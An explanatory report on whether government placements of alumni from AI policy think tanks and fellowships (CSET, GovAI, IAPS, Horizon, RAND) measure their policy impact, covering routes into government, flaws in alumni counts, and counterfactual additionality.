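# Government placements of think tank alumni as a measure of policy impact

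## What is a government placement, and why do think tanks count them?

A government placement is a government post held by someone who previously worked at a particular organisation or held a fellowship from it. Most organisations that talk about placements are think tanks, which research public policy and advise policymakers. Think tanks that work on artificial intelligence (AI) often name former colleagues now at the White House, in Congress or in a ministry as evidence that their work matters. Some also compile an alumni count, which is the number of former staff and fellows who hold or have held government posts.

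Government placements appeal to think tanks as a measure because anyone can check a former colleague's new job title and start date. Think tanks mostly produce advice, which is hard to trace because an official may take half an idea from a report and never mention the source. It is less clear how much an outsider can learn about policy from the job. That depends partly on what the organisation does and how the person got the post.

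### The organisations

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington that studies the security implications of new technologies, especially AI. Its main funder in its early years was Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) does not list Coefficient Giving as a donor. Craig Falls and Google.org top the donor list, and Apple and NVIDIA gave smaller sums.

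GovAI does research and trains people. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes 40 full-time staff, three-month fellowships for people starting or speeding up a career in AI governance, and one-year posts for visiting researchers. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, and its funders include Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy.

RAND is a much larger and older research institution. According to RAND's *How We're Funded*, it has more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors, and government bodies and other public institutions sponsor most of its research. RAND does its AI policy work mainly in the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST), which relies on donors to fund much of its research. CAST employs researchers and also takes fellows, who work under RAND mentors.

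The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a smaller think tank under the legal umbrella of another nonprofit, Rethink Priorities. IAPS takes money only from philanthropic organisations and individuals. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy General Support* lists one grant of $2.9 million from Coefficient Giving. IAPS employs researchers and runs a three-month fellowship. Its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* offers up to 45 people a stipend of $18,000 or $24,000, a mentor and career coaching.

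Unlike the other organisations, the Horizon Institute for Public Service has placing people as its main business. It trains people with technical backgrounds, helps them find a host office and pays them while they work there. Coefficient Giving incubated the programme and put almost $3 million into the 2022 class, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). The Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation have also contributed. Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, came from CSET. While recruiting there, he kept meeting people who knew the technology but had no policy experience, and he had few programmes to send them to.

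So "placement" covers different events. For CSET, it usually means a researcher moved to a government job. For GovAI or IAPS, it may mean someone who spent three months there later found work in government. For Horizon, it means a government position that Horizon arranged and paid for.

### Four routes into government

In the United States, a person from one of these organisations can enter government by four main routes.

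| Route | Who chooses the person | Who pays | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political appointment | The president or senior officials; the Senate must confirm some posts | The government | At the president's pleasure, and rarely beyond the administration |
| Civil service or congressional hire | The hiring agency, or a member or committee of Congress | The government | Usually open-ended in the civil service; in Congress, as long as the office wants the person |
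| IPA assignment | The agency, by agreement with the home institution | The home institution, the agency or both | Up to two years, which the agency can extend by two more |
| Sponsored fellowship | The outside body picks the fellow; fellow and host office then choose each other | The outside body | Usually one or two years |

Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, took the first route. He had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research organisation of the US intelligence agencies, from 2015 to 2018. In March 2021 President Biden gave him senior technology posts at the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates security policy for the president, and at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). CSET shared the news on Twitter, as Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021) noted.

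Ordinary hiring attracts less notice, but the other routes are often meant to lead to it. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellowships are not a long-term solution because government needs permanent in-house expertise. Horizon set base salaries at $105,000 for most fellows and $70,000 for junior fellows. Zwetsloot wanted the pay to be high enough not to put people off, but low enough not to attract anyone who would refuse a government salary afterwards.

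The third route is named after the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, nonprofits and other eligible bodies. While working at the White House, Matheny used it to bring in Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who had been on CSET's founding team. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university each month, according to documents behind the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Britain has similar staff loans, and GovAI has seconded researchers to its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

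A sponsored fellowship differs in that a private body normally pays for it, which has drawn charges of conflict of interest. Horizon's fellowship starts with about ten weeks of part-time training in policymaking. Fellows and host offices then interview each other, and Horizon funds the match if both agree. Other organisations run similar programmes. TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists engineers bound for the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the office of Senator Ron Wyden. Not every fellow goes into government. When Horizon's programme was still a project of Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy announced a first class of 15, some of whom went to think tanks, and Horizon has since helped fellows into RAND and the Brookings Institution. Fellows at think tanks hold no government post, so they should not be counted as government placements,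 even though the programmes call their positions placements.

CSET blurs the line in another way. Its *Empowering Tomorrow’s Leaders* explains that the centre arranges fellowships at federal agencies for its researchers later in their time at CSET. One of them, Josh Goldstein, went to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency while still a CSET researcher.

### The grant that made people a goal

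Putting people into policy jobs was part of CSET's plan from the start. In January 2019 Coefficient Giving recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to launch the centre. The grant page, Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, lists three goals for CSET: to assess technological developments around the world, especially in countries of interest to US policymakers; to write reports and give briefings with practical policy options; and to prepare staff, students, faculty and affiliates for key roles in the policy community.

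Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* gives a reason for funding people as well as research. The funder wanted to reduce catastrophic risks from very powerful AI, but often could not tell whether a given policy would help or hurt. For instance, tighter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce the danger, or it might let countries with lower safety standards take the lead.

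The essay shows how such doubt lowers a grant's expected value. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units. If there is also a 20% chance that the grant does 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units. A funder with this doubt has reason to hold off on supporting particular laws and to spend on research and on capable people, who can be useful whichever policy turns out to be right. Coefficient Giving did both, and its "field-building" grants were meant to find and support such people.

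But the same reasoning limits what we can conclude from a placement. If the funder backed people partly because it did not yet know which policies it wanted, a former CSET researcher joining the government meets the third goal whatever they do there.

Matheny's case shows that meeting this goal can also hurt a think tank. On the 2019 grant page, Open Philanthropy called his leadership a substantial part of the case for the grant and warned that if he left, it would need to reconsider its support for CSET's future plans. Two years later he left for the White House. Few roles in the policy community are more important, so this was about as good a result under the third goal as CSET could have hoped for. It was also a serious loss by the funder's own list of risks, which an alumni count doesn't reflect.

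In August 2021 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended a further $38.9 million for CSET over three years, adding to its original support, particularly for work on security and AI. The funder gave no view of Matheny's departure in its short notice, so the renewal doesn't show whether it saw the departure as a success or simply trusted the people who stayed. Matheny's successor, Dewey Murdick, told the university newspaper, in The Hoya's *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, that the grant was a "huge tangible validation" of the centre's work and policy impact. In its own announcement, CSET listed former staff at the NSC, OSTP and Congress a few lines away from its count of more than 120 reports.

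Matheny also remained valuable to the funder after he left CSET for government. He became RAND's president in July 2022, and Open Philanthropy then gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at his discretion. He put part of it into a new technology policy training programme. Part of a second gift of $10.5 million, also to be spent at his discretion, went to training too. CSET's former director was now helping to build another talent pipeline, meaning the recruiting, training and introductions that supply government with staff.

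### A wider habit

American think tanks in fields other than AI have also supplied incoming administrations with staff for decades, and they often publicize it. Harvard's Belfer Center, which dates from the 1970s, works on security and science policy. Its newsletter feature *Center Alumni Tapped to Serve the Nation* (2021) counted more than a dozen members of its community in the Biden administration, including the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan.

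The people in the feature had very different ties to the centre. Aditi Kumar, who went to the Pentagon, had been its executive director. Marcus Comiter, who led an AI engineering division at the Defense Department, had been a non-resident fellow. Caitlin Conley, an Army major whom the Defense Department later lent to the NSC, had directed a Belfer project as a student. The centre could fairly be proud of all three, but it would be odd to count each career as the same amount of Belfer influence.

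AI think tanks show similar lists to applicants as well as donors. RAND's job advert, *AI Policy Research Resident*, mentions alumni at the NSC, the Defense Department and Congress, and in the same sentence at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. This helps ambitious applicants judge where the job might lead. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* similarly mentions staff, affiliates and alumni who have worked at the NSC, OSTP and the Senate.

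### Three claims behind one number

People who cite an alumni count may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The most modest claim is that the organisation trains able people. A government job is some evidence of this, since an employer chose to hire the person. It is weaker evidence if the organisation was very selective. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025 for fewer than a hundred fellowship places, so many of its fellows were probably strong candidates before they arrived. Horizon mostly confines itself to this claim. Zwetsloot says that it takes no policy positions and leaves the agenda to fellows and their hosts. One of the successes he cites is a fellow who helped run the federal programme of free COVID tests and masks, which was useful public work but unrelated to AI policy.

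A bolder claim is that the organisation has access to officials, who take its calls, read its drafts or ask for its advice. Having former colleagues in office may make access easier, but a placement alone does not show that the organisation has it. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that in the White House he answered only to the president and senior staff. An organisation can also gain access without anyone leaving it. Markus Anderljung, for example, served as a vice-chair in drawing up the EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose AI models while on GovAI's staff.

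The boldest claim is that the organisation changes policy, but the best-known precedent in the funder's own writing did not involve a placement. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, Ash Carter and colleagues at Harvard wrote a report, funded by the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations, on the danger of its nuclear weapons going astray. Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn later said that the report had an "astounding effect", and after the briefing Carter stayed behind with Senate aides to draft what became the Nunn-Lugar Act, which paid for dismantling thousands of warheads. The report was not the only cause, since the senators' staff were already working on a similar scheme, as Open Philanthropy acknowledges in a footnote. Carter was working at a university at the time, and his senior government posts, including Secretary of Defense,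 came later.

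## How many people have moved into government, and can the counts be trusted?

There is no reliable public count of the people who have moved from AI think tanks into government. Some organisations publish the percentage of alumni who stayed in the field, which usually includes those working at think tanks or companies. Others name alumni who entered government, usually without saying how many went elsewhere. This information shows that placements happen regularly, but not what share of alumni they represent.

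### What the organisations publish

GovAI publishes something close to an outcome rate. In its annual report for 2025, it wrote that about 60% of its alumni had settled into a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others were in graduate school, temporary roles or other fields. But the 60% includes governance jobs outside government. GovAI lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's AI testing body, as destinations without saying how many people went to each.

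Even the number of fellows is uncertain. GovAI's director put the 2025 total at 74 in his opening note, while the chapter on training gives 81. The gap is small and may just reflect different rules for who counts as a fellow, but GovAI doesn't explain it.

Horizon Institute for Public Service publishes two rates that are easy to confuse. Its placement rate is the share of fellows who find a host office, and its retention rate is the share of alumni who stay in policy work after the fellowship. Its summer 2025 advert, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, gave a placement rate of 100% and a retention rate of more than 90%. A year later, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), Horizon called the placement rate a matching rate and put it at "nearly 100%", with retention still over 90%.

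Neither rate counts only government jobs. The placement rate includes fellows at think tanks, which are the only hosts open to junior fellows. The retention rate covers "policy and government", which could include think tank jobs. The 2025 advert also gives a second retention figure, 100%, for which Horizon included alumni who had gone on to graduate programmes.

Horizon's totals vary as well. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a funding recommendation written while Antony Blinken was Secretary of State, put the number of fellows placed at more than 50. Two later Horizon job adverts give different totals, although both mention plans for 2026. *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship* gives more than 80 fellows placed since 2022, with 35 more to come in 2026, while *Program Director, Talent* gives more than 100 experts. The larger number may include the class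 then in training. All three totals include fellows at think tanks.

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* comes closer to a count of government posts. It found nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It also reported fellows at the Defense Department, the Commerce Department and the White House, but didn't say how many.

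The other organisations mostly give names. IAPS described the background and next step of all 12 people in its first fellowship class, which finished in October 2024. That is more useful than a percentage, because readers can work out the share themselves. CSET has an alumni page on its website, separate from its staff list. But a count of former staff would miss people like Josh Goldstein, who has worked at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) but is still listed as a research fellow in CSET's *Our Team*. RAND's advert for AI policy residents lists government employers but gives no numbers.

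### A count across nine fellowships

For *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Christopher Clay manually reviewed the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows. They came from nine programmes, including GovAI, IAPS, the ERA fellowship in Cambridge and MATS, which mainly trains technical AI safety researchers.

Clay mainly wanted to know how many people do more than one fellowship. He found that 139 of the 647 people (21.5%) had done at least one other. Of the 647, 12.4% had done another beforehand and 11.1% did one afterwards, with a few people in both groups. The share who went on to another varied by programme.

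| Programme | Profiles | Went on to another fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 14.9% |
| Talos Network | 62 | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 17.3% |
| PIBBS | 31 | 9.7% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 0% |
| IAPS | 12 | 0% |

Clay has not published the share of alumni in government for any of these programmes, but his preliminary results give a rough upper limit. About 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety, and most of those were at nonprofits. If those figures are right, fewer than 40% of all alumni were doing AI safety work in government, companies and universities combined. Clay warns that he produced these results quickly, with AI tools and his own judgement of who counted as working in AI safety.

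The bigger problem is that Clay could only find people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. He estimates that they make up between a third and a half of all alumni. One reader pointed out that MATS claims 446 alumni, about twice as many as Clay found, and suspected that people who leave AI safety are less likely to keep the fellowship on their profile. If that is right, the 80% figure is too high.

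Some of the figures for small programmes also conflict. Clay counts nine direct moves between GovAI and IAPS, but records only four of the 12 IAPS alumni as having done any other fellowship. His table shows nobody going on to another fellowship after IAPS, but IAPS itself reported that Christian Chung, from its 2024 class, was heading for a fellowship at RAND. The finding that many fellows pass through more than one programme is probably sound, but the IAPS row in the table deserves little weight.

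### How a count can mislead

Many lists omit the total number of people who could have appeared on them. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 former fellows who work on risks from advanced AI, and four of them (15%) are at government AI institutes. But ERA has supported more than 200 fellows, so if those four were the only ones in government, the share would be about 2%. ERA presents the names as a selection and claims no rate, so calculating one from the 27 would be the reader's mistake.

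A full class list lets anyone check a fellowship's headcount. TechCongress' *June 2023 Congressional Innovation Fellows* names ten people and the congressional office or committee that hosted each of them, but it doesn't list where they worked afterwards.

It also matters whether a count covers everyone who has ever served in government or only those serving now. GovAI's adverts, such as *DC Fellowship 2025/26*, refer to anyone with government experience. This is a fair way to describe a team's expertise, but it includes people who left government long ago and people who moved from government to GovAI. People in the second group are not placements, because the government job came first. Jake Steckler, for example, was a legislative fellow in the Senate and an Army officer before he became a GovAI scholar (GovAI, *Jake Steckler*). John Lidiard advised the UK government on digital technology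 policy and supported AISI's tests for misuse before he moved to GovAI (GovAI, *John Lidiard*).

A count of people who have ever served in government can only go up, while a count of people serving now can fall sharply after an election. Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team* reports that the officials who wrote the Biden administration's AI policy are now out of office and hoping to return. The first count would still include them, but the second would not.

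A headcount also omits seniority. Yvette Bourcicot, a senior fellow in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, was Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of the Army, where she led teams writing personnel policy for 1.4 million soldiers and civilians. Tereza Zoumpalova, from the 2024 class, had been an intern at the European Parliament. A tally of fellows with government experience would count them equally. Readers can correct for this using IAPS's descriptions of the two jobs, but not using ERA's list, which gives employers without job titles.

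Some posts have little to do with AI. Brian O'Neil worked at biotech startups, took a master's degree in biological threats and infectious diseases, and then became a Horizon fellow. According to Georgetown University's *Alumni Profiles*, he started at the Council on Strategic Risks, a think tank, and then moved to the executive branch. Horizon set out to support careers like his, since it covers biotechnology as well as AI, but this makes its totals too high to use as a count of AI policy staff.

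In a count of alumni, a short or loose tie can look the same as years of employment. Adam Beaumont, whom AISI hired as its interim director, had worked in government since 2007. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that he had also recently become a policy fellow at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. Cambridge could truthfully say that one of its fellows ran AISI, though the fellowship can hardly explain an 18-year career. Similarly, Aditi Kumar, the Belfer Center's former executive director, is now a non-resident fellow at CSET, but her Pentagon job should not count for CSET because she held it before she became a fellow there.

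Lists also go out of date. ERA's alumni list places Claire Dennis at GovAI, but a profile higher up the same page gives her employer as Microsoft. The list also places Gabriel Mukobi at the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. An outdated list can make a count too high if it includes people who have left government, or too low if it misses former fellows who have just joined.

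Finally, some people don't want to appear on a list. Transformer noted that Beaumont, like many people who have worked in intelligence, has little online presence. His LinkedIn page gives his years in government, but others may publish nothing. Counts based on public profiles will therefore tend to miss people in intelligence and defence, which matters most for organisations that specialise in security, such as CSET. An organisation that respects requests for privacy may have a better record than it can show, and outsiders can't check this.

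### One career, several claims

Even if every organisation counted its own alumni correctly, adding the counts together would give too high a total, because more than one organisation can count the same person. Jade Leung, for example, helped to found GovAI and led its research and partnerships when it was based at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. She then became governance lead at OpenAI. She is now the Prime Minister's AI adviser and the chief technology officer of AISI, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*, and she remains a GovAI affiliate.

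GovAI, Oxford and OpenAI could each correctly list Leung as a former colleague who now works in government. Adding their lists together would count her three times, or six times if they counted posts instead of people, since she holds two. GovAI has the strongest claim to have shaped her views on AI governance because it employed her in a leading role in its early days. But OpenAI employed her more recently, and a headcount offers no way to divide the credit.

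Overlap between fellowships makes double counting more common. Calvin Duff spent a decade in the British Foreign Office, completed a winter fellowship at GovAI and then joined IAPS as a senior fellow in 2026. If he returns to government, both organisations could count him, although he was a diplomat before he joined either. People can also belong to two organisations at once, as Lennart Heim does by working at RAND while being an adjunct fellow at GovAI.

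### One class, three placement rates

The number of people in the 2024 IAPS class who count as having moved into government depends heavily on the definition. The table applies three reasonable definitions to the same 12 people, using career information that IAPS published a few months after the fellowship ended.

| Who counts | Fellows who qualify | Placement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone reported as taking a new government job after the fellowship | None | 0 of 12 (0%) |
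| Anyone working for a national government when IAPS published the list, including contractors | Christopher Covino, Sumaya Nur Adan | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Anyone who has ever worked for a government, parliament or intergovernmental body, including interns | Covino, Adan, Christian Chung, Ulysse Richard, Tereza Zoumpalova | 5 of 12 (42%) |

The strictest definition is the best guide to whether the fellowship led to government work. Covino doesn't meet it because he was already a contractor at CISA and went back to that work. Adan is harder to classify because IAPS doesn't say when she started advising Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on AI risk. If she took the job after the fellowship, the first rate rises from zero to 8%. It could also have risen later, because another fellow, Jamie Bernardi, was planning to look for a role in UK AI policy.

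The widest definition adds people whose government work is weak evidence of IAPS's impact. Chung had been a foreign affairs analyst for the US government for more than ten years. Richard was a consultant at the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and stayed there. Including them is fair when describing the experience of the class, but 42% would be a badly misleading measure of what IAPS achieved.

A looser test of success, closer to the one GovAI uses, would produce a much higher figure. Eleven of the 12 (92%) had work on AI policy or governance, or had it lined up, if the count includes companies, think tanks and part-time roles. IAPS could have advertised that rate even though nobody in the class clearly moved into government, but it published the careers instead.

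With only 12 people in the class, each person changes the rate by about eight percentage points. A larger class would make the figures steadier, but they would still depend on which definition is used.

### What happens if funders reward the count

An organisation that wants a higher placement rate can train its fellows better, introduce them to more officials or help them through government hiring. It can also admit people who are already on their way into government, which is probably the easiest method and does the least good.

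Suppose a programme admits 100 people, of whom 20 would enter government anyway, and it persuades or helps 20 of the other 80 to enter too. Its placement rate is 40%, and half of the placements are additional, meaning they would not have happened without the programme.

The next year it admits 80 people who are already bound for government and 20 who are not. It helps the second group as effectively as before, so five of them enter government. The placement rate rises to 85%, and a funder who looked only at that rate would reward the programme even though its additional placements had fallen from 20 to five.

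In general, if *s* is the share of the class already bound for government and *e* is the share of the others whom the programme brings in, the placement rate is *s* + (1 − *s*)*e*. The programme is responsible only for the second part, (1 − *s*)*e*. Raising *s* therefore increases the placement rate but reduces the programme's contribution to it.

Funders pay attention to such figures. Founders Pledge recommended Horizon partly for its record of securing good posts. It cited a 100% placement rate and noted that every fellow who had finished was still in policy or public service. It also interviewed fellows and other people in Washington, and said it was too early to judge the fellowship's effect on careers with confidence. Such a recommendation creates a much weaker incentive than a grant that pays for each placement.

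Several programmes have also moved towards people with government experience. Horizon has added a senior level for people who typically have at least 12 years of work experience. It also runs an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which Binghamton University describes as a way to place experienced professionals in executive branch offices as soon as possible. GovAI planned an autumn 2026 round of its policy course aimed at congressional and executive branch staff and think tank researchers. It has also built its first full database of alumni careers and intends to use it to refine how it selects fellows.

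At least 11 of the 28 fellows in IAPS's 2026 class had already worked for a national government, a legislature or the armed forces, and three were still doing so. Ben Carroll works at AISI, Fabio Garcia is a US Marine Corps pilot, and Jack He is an official in Australia's industry department. If all three returned to those jobs and were counted as placements, IAPS would have a placement rate of 11% even if no fellow had changed jobs.

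None of this is evidence that a programme chose people to improve its numbers. Programmes have good reasons to admit officials. A Marine pilot working on autonomous aircraft may use what he learns about AI soon after he returns, while a student may need years to reach a job with any responsibility. Horizon's main fellowship still requires no policy experience. GovAI could use its database to find the applicants a fellowship would help most, just as easily as those most likely to succeed without one. IAPS, whose fellows most clearly include serving officials, published enough detail about their careers for anyone to see that they already worked in government.

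Showing that the incentive had changed behaviour would require admissions records from before and after a funder began to reward placements, and those records are private. A programme could remove much of the doubt by recording at admission which fellows already worked in government or had an offer from it, and excluding them from its placement rate. The rate would still include fellows who were likely to apply for government jobs anyway. Comparing fellows with finalists who just missed out is a better test, and The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows’ career trajectories?* makes that comparison for four American programmes.

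## Would these people have entered government anyway?

Many of them probably would have entered government anyway. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) found that 57% of unsuccessful finalists for four American public service fellowships later worked in government at some point. AI policy organisations do not appear to have published a similar figure for the applicants they reject, so outsiders have to estimate how many of their placements would not have happened otherwise.

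### Entry and replacement

An organisation deserves credit for a placement only if things would have gone differently without it. That depends on whether the person would have reached a similar post anyway, and on who would have filled the post if that person had not.

Suppose a physicist takes a fellowship at a think tank and then joins the staff of a Senate committee. If she had already applied for the job before the fellowship, the fellowship probably made little difference. If she would otherwise have stayed in her laboratory, the placement is an effect of the fellowship. But the committee would have hired somebody else if she had not taken the job. If the runner-up knew as much about AI, the fellowship changed the physicist's career without giving the committee better staff.

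Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, applies both tests in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). If a placement fails either one, she argues, the programme has "moved a person around rather than adding one". She audited 17 programmes and found that none had published anything on replacement, which is harder to study because it requires asking employers. The closest evidence she found was from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, which reported 15 cases in which an employer hired someone it had not otherwise been considering.

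Whether someone else would have filled the post depends partly on the route into government. Someone will usually fill a political appointment or an ordinary vacancy. A sponsored fellow may hold a position that the office could not afford to fund, and that might have stayed empty without the sponsor. But congressional offices can often choose between sponsors. David Shorr interviewed supervisors of early TechCongress fellows for *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (2018). One supervisor compared them with fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), and another with fellows from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation. Without TechCongress, these offices may have taken fellows from another sponsor.

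Seniority matters too. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety research programmes in 2026, while the field was short of senior mentors and experienced managers. If government hiring is similar, an agency would find another junior recruit much more easily than another senior one. But senior people are also the most likely to reach government without a think tank's help.

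### CSET's founding team

CSET's founders show how much an organisation's choice of staff can explain why its alumni enter government. Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant page described eight of the founders, including Jason Matheny. Five of the eight had already held government posts, most of them senior.

| Founder | Role at CSET | Government posts before CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Director | Director of IARPA; Assistant Director of National Intelligence |
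| Dewey Murdick | Director of data science | Chief analytics officer and deputy chief scientist at the Department of Homeland Security; office co-director at IARPA |
| William Hannas | Lead analyst | Member of the CIA's Senior Intelligence Service |
| Jamie Baker | Distinguished fellow | State Department; NSC; 15 years as a judge on the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces |
| Michael Sulmeyer | Senior fellow | Director for cyber plans and operations in the Office of the Secretary of Defense |
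| Tessa Baker | Director of operations | None listed, but she had advised government executives as a consultant |
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy and plans | None listed, but she had advised policymakers on AI while at Open Philanthropy |
| Ben Buchanan | Faculty fellow | None listed |

Matheny and Buchanan both went on to the Biden White House, but the case for crediting CSET differs between them. When Coefficient Giving made the grant, Matheny had already run IARPA and was serving on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018. The funder had asked leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking about him and concluded that they respected him. A president looking for a senior technology adviser could have found Matheny without CSET.

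CSET may still have helped. Matheny had left IARPA in 2018 and could have joined a company or returned to global health, where he had worked for many years. Instead he spent two years leading CSET, in regular contact with the people who make AI and security policy. That may have made him a stronger candidate or affected which job he got, but saying that CSET put him in government would overstate its role.

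Buchanan's case is stronger evidence that CSET made a difference. His listed record shows no earlier government post, and Matheny, who brought him into the White House, had led CSET while Buchanan was a fellow there. Even so, Buchanan already taught at Georgetown's School of Foreign Service and had published a book on cybersecurity. Georgetown was also the home institution for his IPA assignment, so he could have been eligible for one without CSET. CSET's most plausible contribution was a working relationship with Matheny.

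If Hannas or Sulmeyer returned to government, CSET's alumni count would rise by one, even though the CIA or the Pentagon had mostly shaped that person's career. People who joined CSET early in their careers would be a fairer test. CSET helps arrange federal fellowships for its researchers, so it can claim credit more directly for Josh Goldstein's time at CISA than for Matheny's appointment.

Careers also seem hard to redirect later on. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* (October 2026) looked at 27 people who had led AI at federal agencies. The job had mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them. Brookings studied people leaving government, so its finding doesn't show how they got in. But if a senior AI post rarely changes an established career, a short fellowship probably won't either. A fellowship may do more for a 25-year-old whose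 career is still open.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a think tank lists 40 alumni who have held government posts. Of these, 26 are still in post, and 15 of the 26 work on AI.

If 60% of those 15 would have reached similar posts anyway, the other six are additional placements. If half of those six posts would otherwise have gone to someone equally able, the think tank can claim to have filled three posts better than government would have done without it.

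In symbols, let *n* be the number of alumni now in AI posts and *a* the share of them who would have reached similar posts anyway. Let *r* be the share of additional placements in which someone equally able would otherwise have had the job. Then:

Additional placements = *n*(1 − *a*) = 15 × 0.4 = 6

Posts filled better = *n*(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) = 15 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 3

The table changes one assumption at a time and holds the others constant. Fractions of a post are averages.

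| Assumption | Additional placements | Posts filled better |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6 | 3 |
| 30% would have entered anyway | 10.5 | 5.25 |
| 90% would have entered anyway | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 20% of the posts would have gone to someone equally able | 6 | 4.8 |
| 80% of the posts would have gone to someone equally able | 6 | 1.2 |
| All 26 people in post count, whatever they work on | 10.4 | 5.2 |

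The assumption about entry matters most here. Moving it by 30 percentage points in either direction gives answers from 0.75 to 5.25, a sevenfold range. The same change to the assumption about replacement gives 1.2 to 4.8, a fourfold range. This is because *a* starts higher than *r*, and a one-point change in the larger share changes the total more. If 40% would have entered anyway and 80% of the posts would have gone to someone equally able, replacement would matter more.

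Placement counts are especially hard to interpret when an organisation hires former officials, who might have returned to government anyway. If 90% of the 15 alumni would have entered government anyway, 1.5 placements are additional. If the true share is 95%, only 0.75 are, and an outsider has no way to tell which share is right.

Cutting the list from 40 names to 15 removed more people than the two assumptions combined. But that step is much harder to dispute, because anyone with the names can look up who is still in post and what they do.

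A headcount misses the benefit of getting people into government sooner. In a reply to Thomas-Walters, Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote that MATS mainly aims to speed people into AI safety careers and does not expect to be the deciding factor in every hire. In the example, nine of the 15 people would have reached similar posts anyway. If the think tank got each of them there a year early, it added nine years of service, as much as the six additional placements would add if they lasted 18 months each. Organisations that claim this benefit could count years of service instead of people.

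### Evidence from other fellowships

Some older fellowships have faced the same questions, but few have used a comparison group. By December 2025, TechCongress had placed 130 fellows in Congress, and 35 of them (27%) had become full-time congressional staff, according to its report *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). This rate is easier to interpret than a retention rate for all policy work because it covers one kind of job, but it doesn't show how many of the 35 would have worked in Congress without the fellowship.

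For his evaluation, Shorr interviewed ten current and former fellows and seven supervisors, four of them Democrats and three Republicans. The Ford Foundation funded the work, according to FedScoop's *Tech fellows provide value for members of Congress*. One fellow had arrived with no idea of what policymaking involved, and probably would not have applied for a congressional job. Another put their success down to being "an activist more than a technologist", and might well have found another way in. So even within one small programme, fellows can differ widely in how likely they were to enter government anyway.

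Shorr's interviews also cover a fellow who did a departed colleague's work until the office found a permanent successor. That fellow was partly a substitute for ordinary staff. But TechCongress also hopes that offices will create new technology posts after seeing what a technologist can do. By 2018, the offices of Senators Ron Wyden and Brian Schatz had each kept a fellow on as permanent staff. If those posts were new, the fellows displaced nobody. Shorr's printed list of questions has none about whom the supervisors would otherwise have hired, and he wrote that his project did not focus on judging performance.

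AAAS has run science and technology policy fellowships since 1973, and they have more than 4,000 alumni. AAAS reports that 76% of alumni continued to advocate for specific policies and 88% gained lasting professional connections, but it gives no figures for similar scientists who did not take part. Scientists who apply to spend a year in government are probably more interested in policy than most of their colleagues, so some would have advocated for policies anyway.

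The strongest evidence on entry comes from Linos and colleagues, whose work at The People Lab covered four programmes: the Presidential Management Fellows (a federal scheme that the Trump administration has since dismantled), Foster America, Govern For America and the Public Rights Project. The researchers compared fellows with finalists who did not take part, using up to 19 years of career records for each of 2,141 people in 17 cohorts. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how each group's government employment changed after the application and so removes any fixed gap that existed between the groups beforehand.

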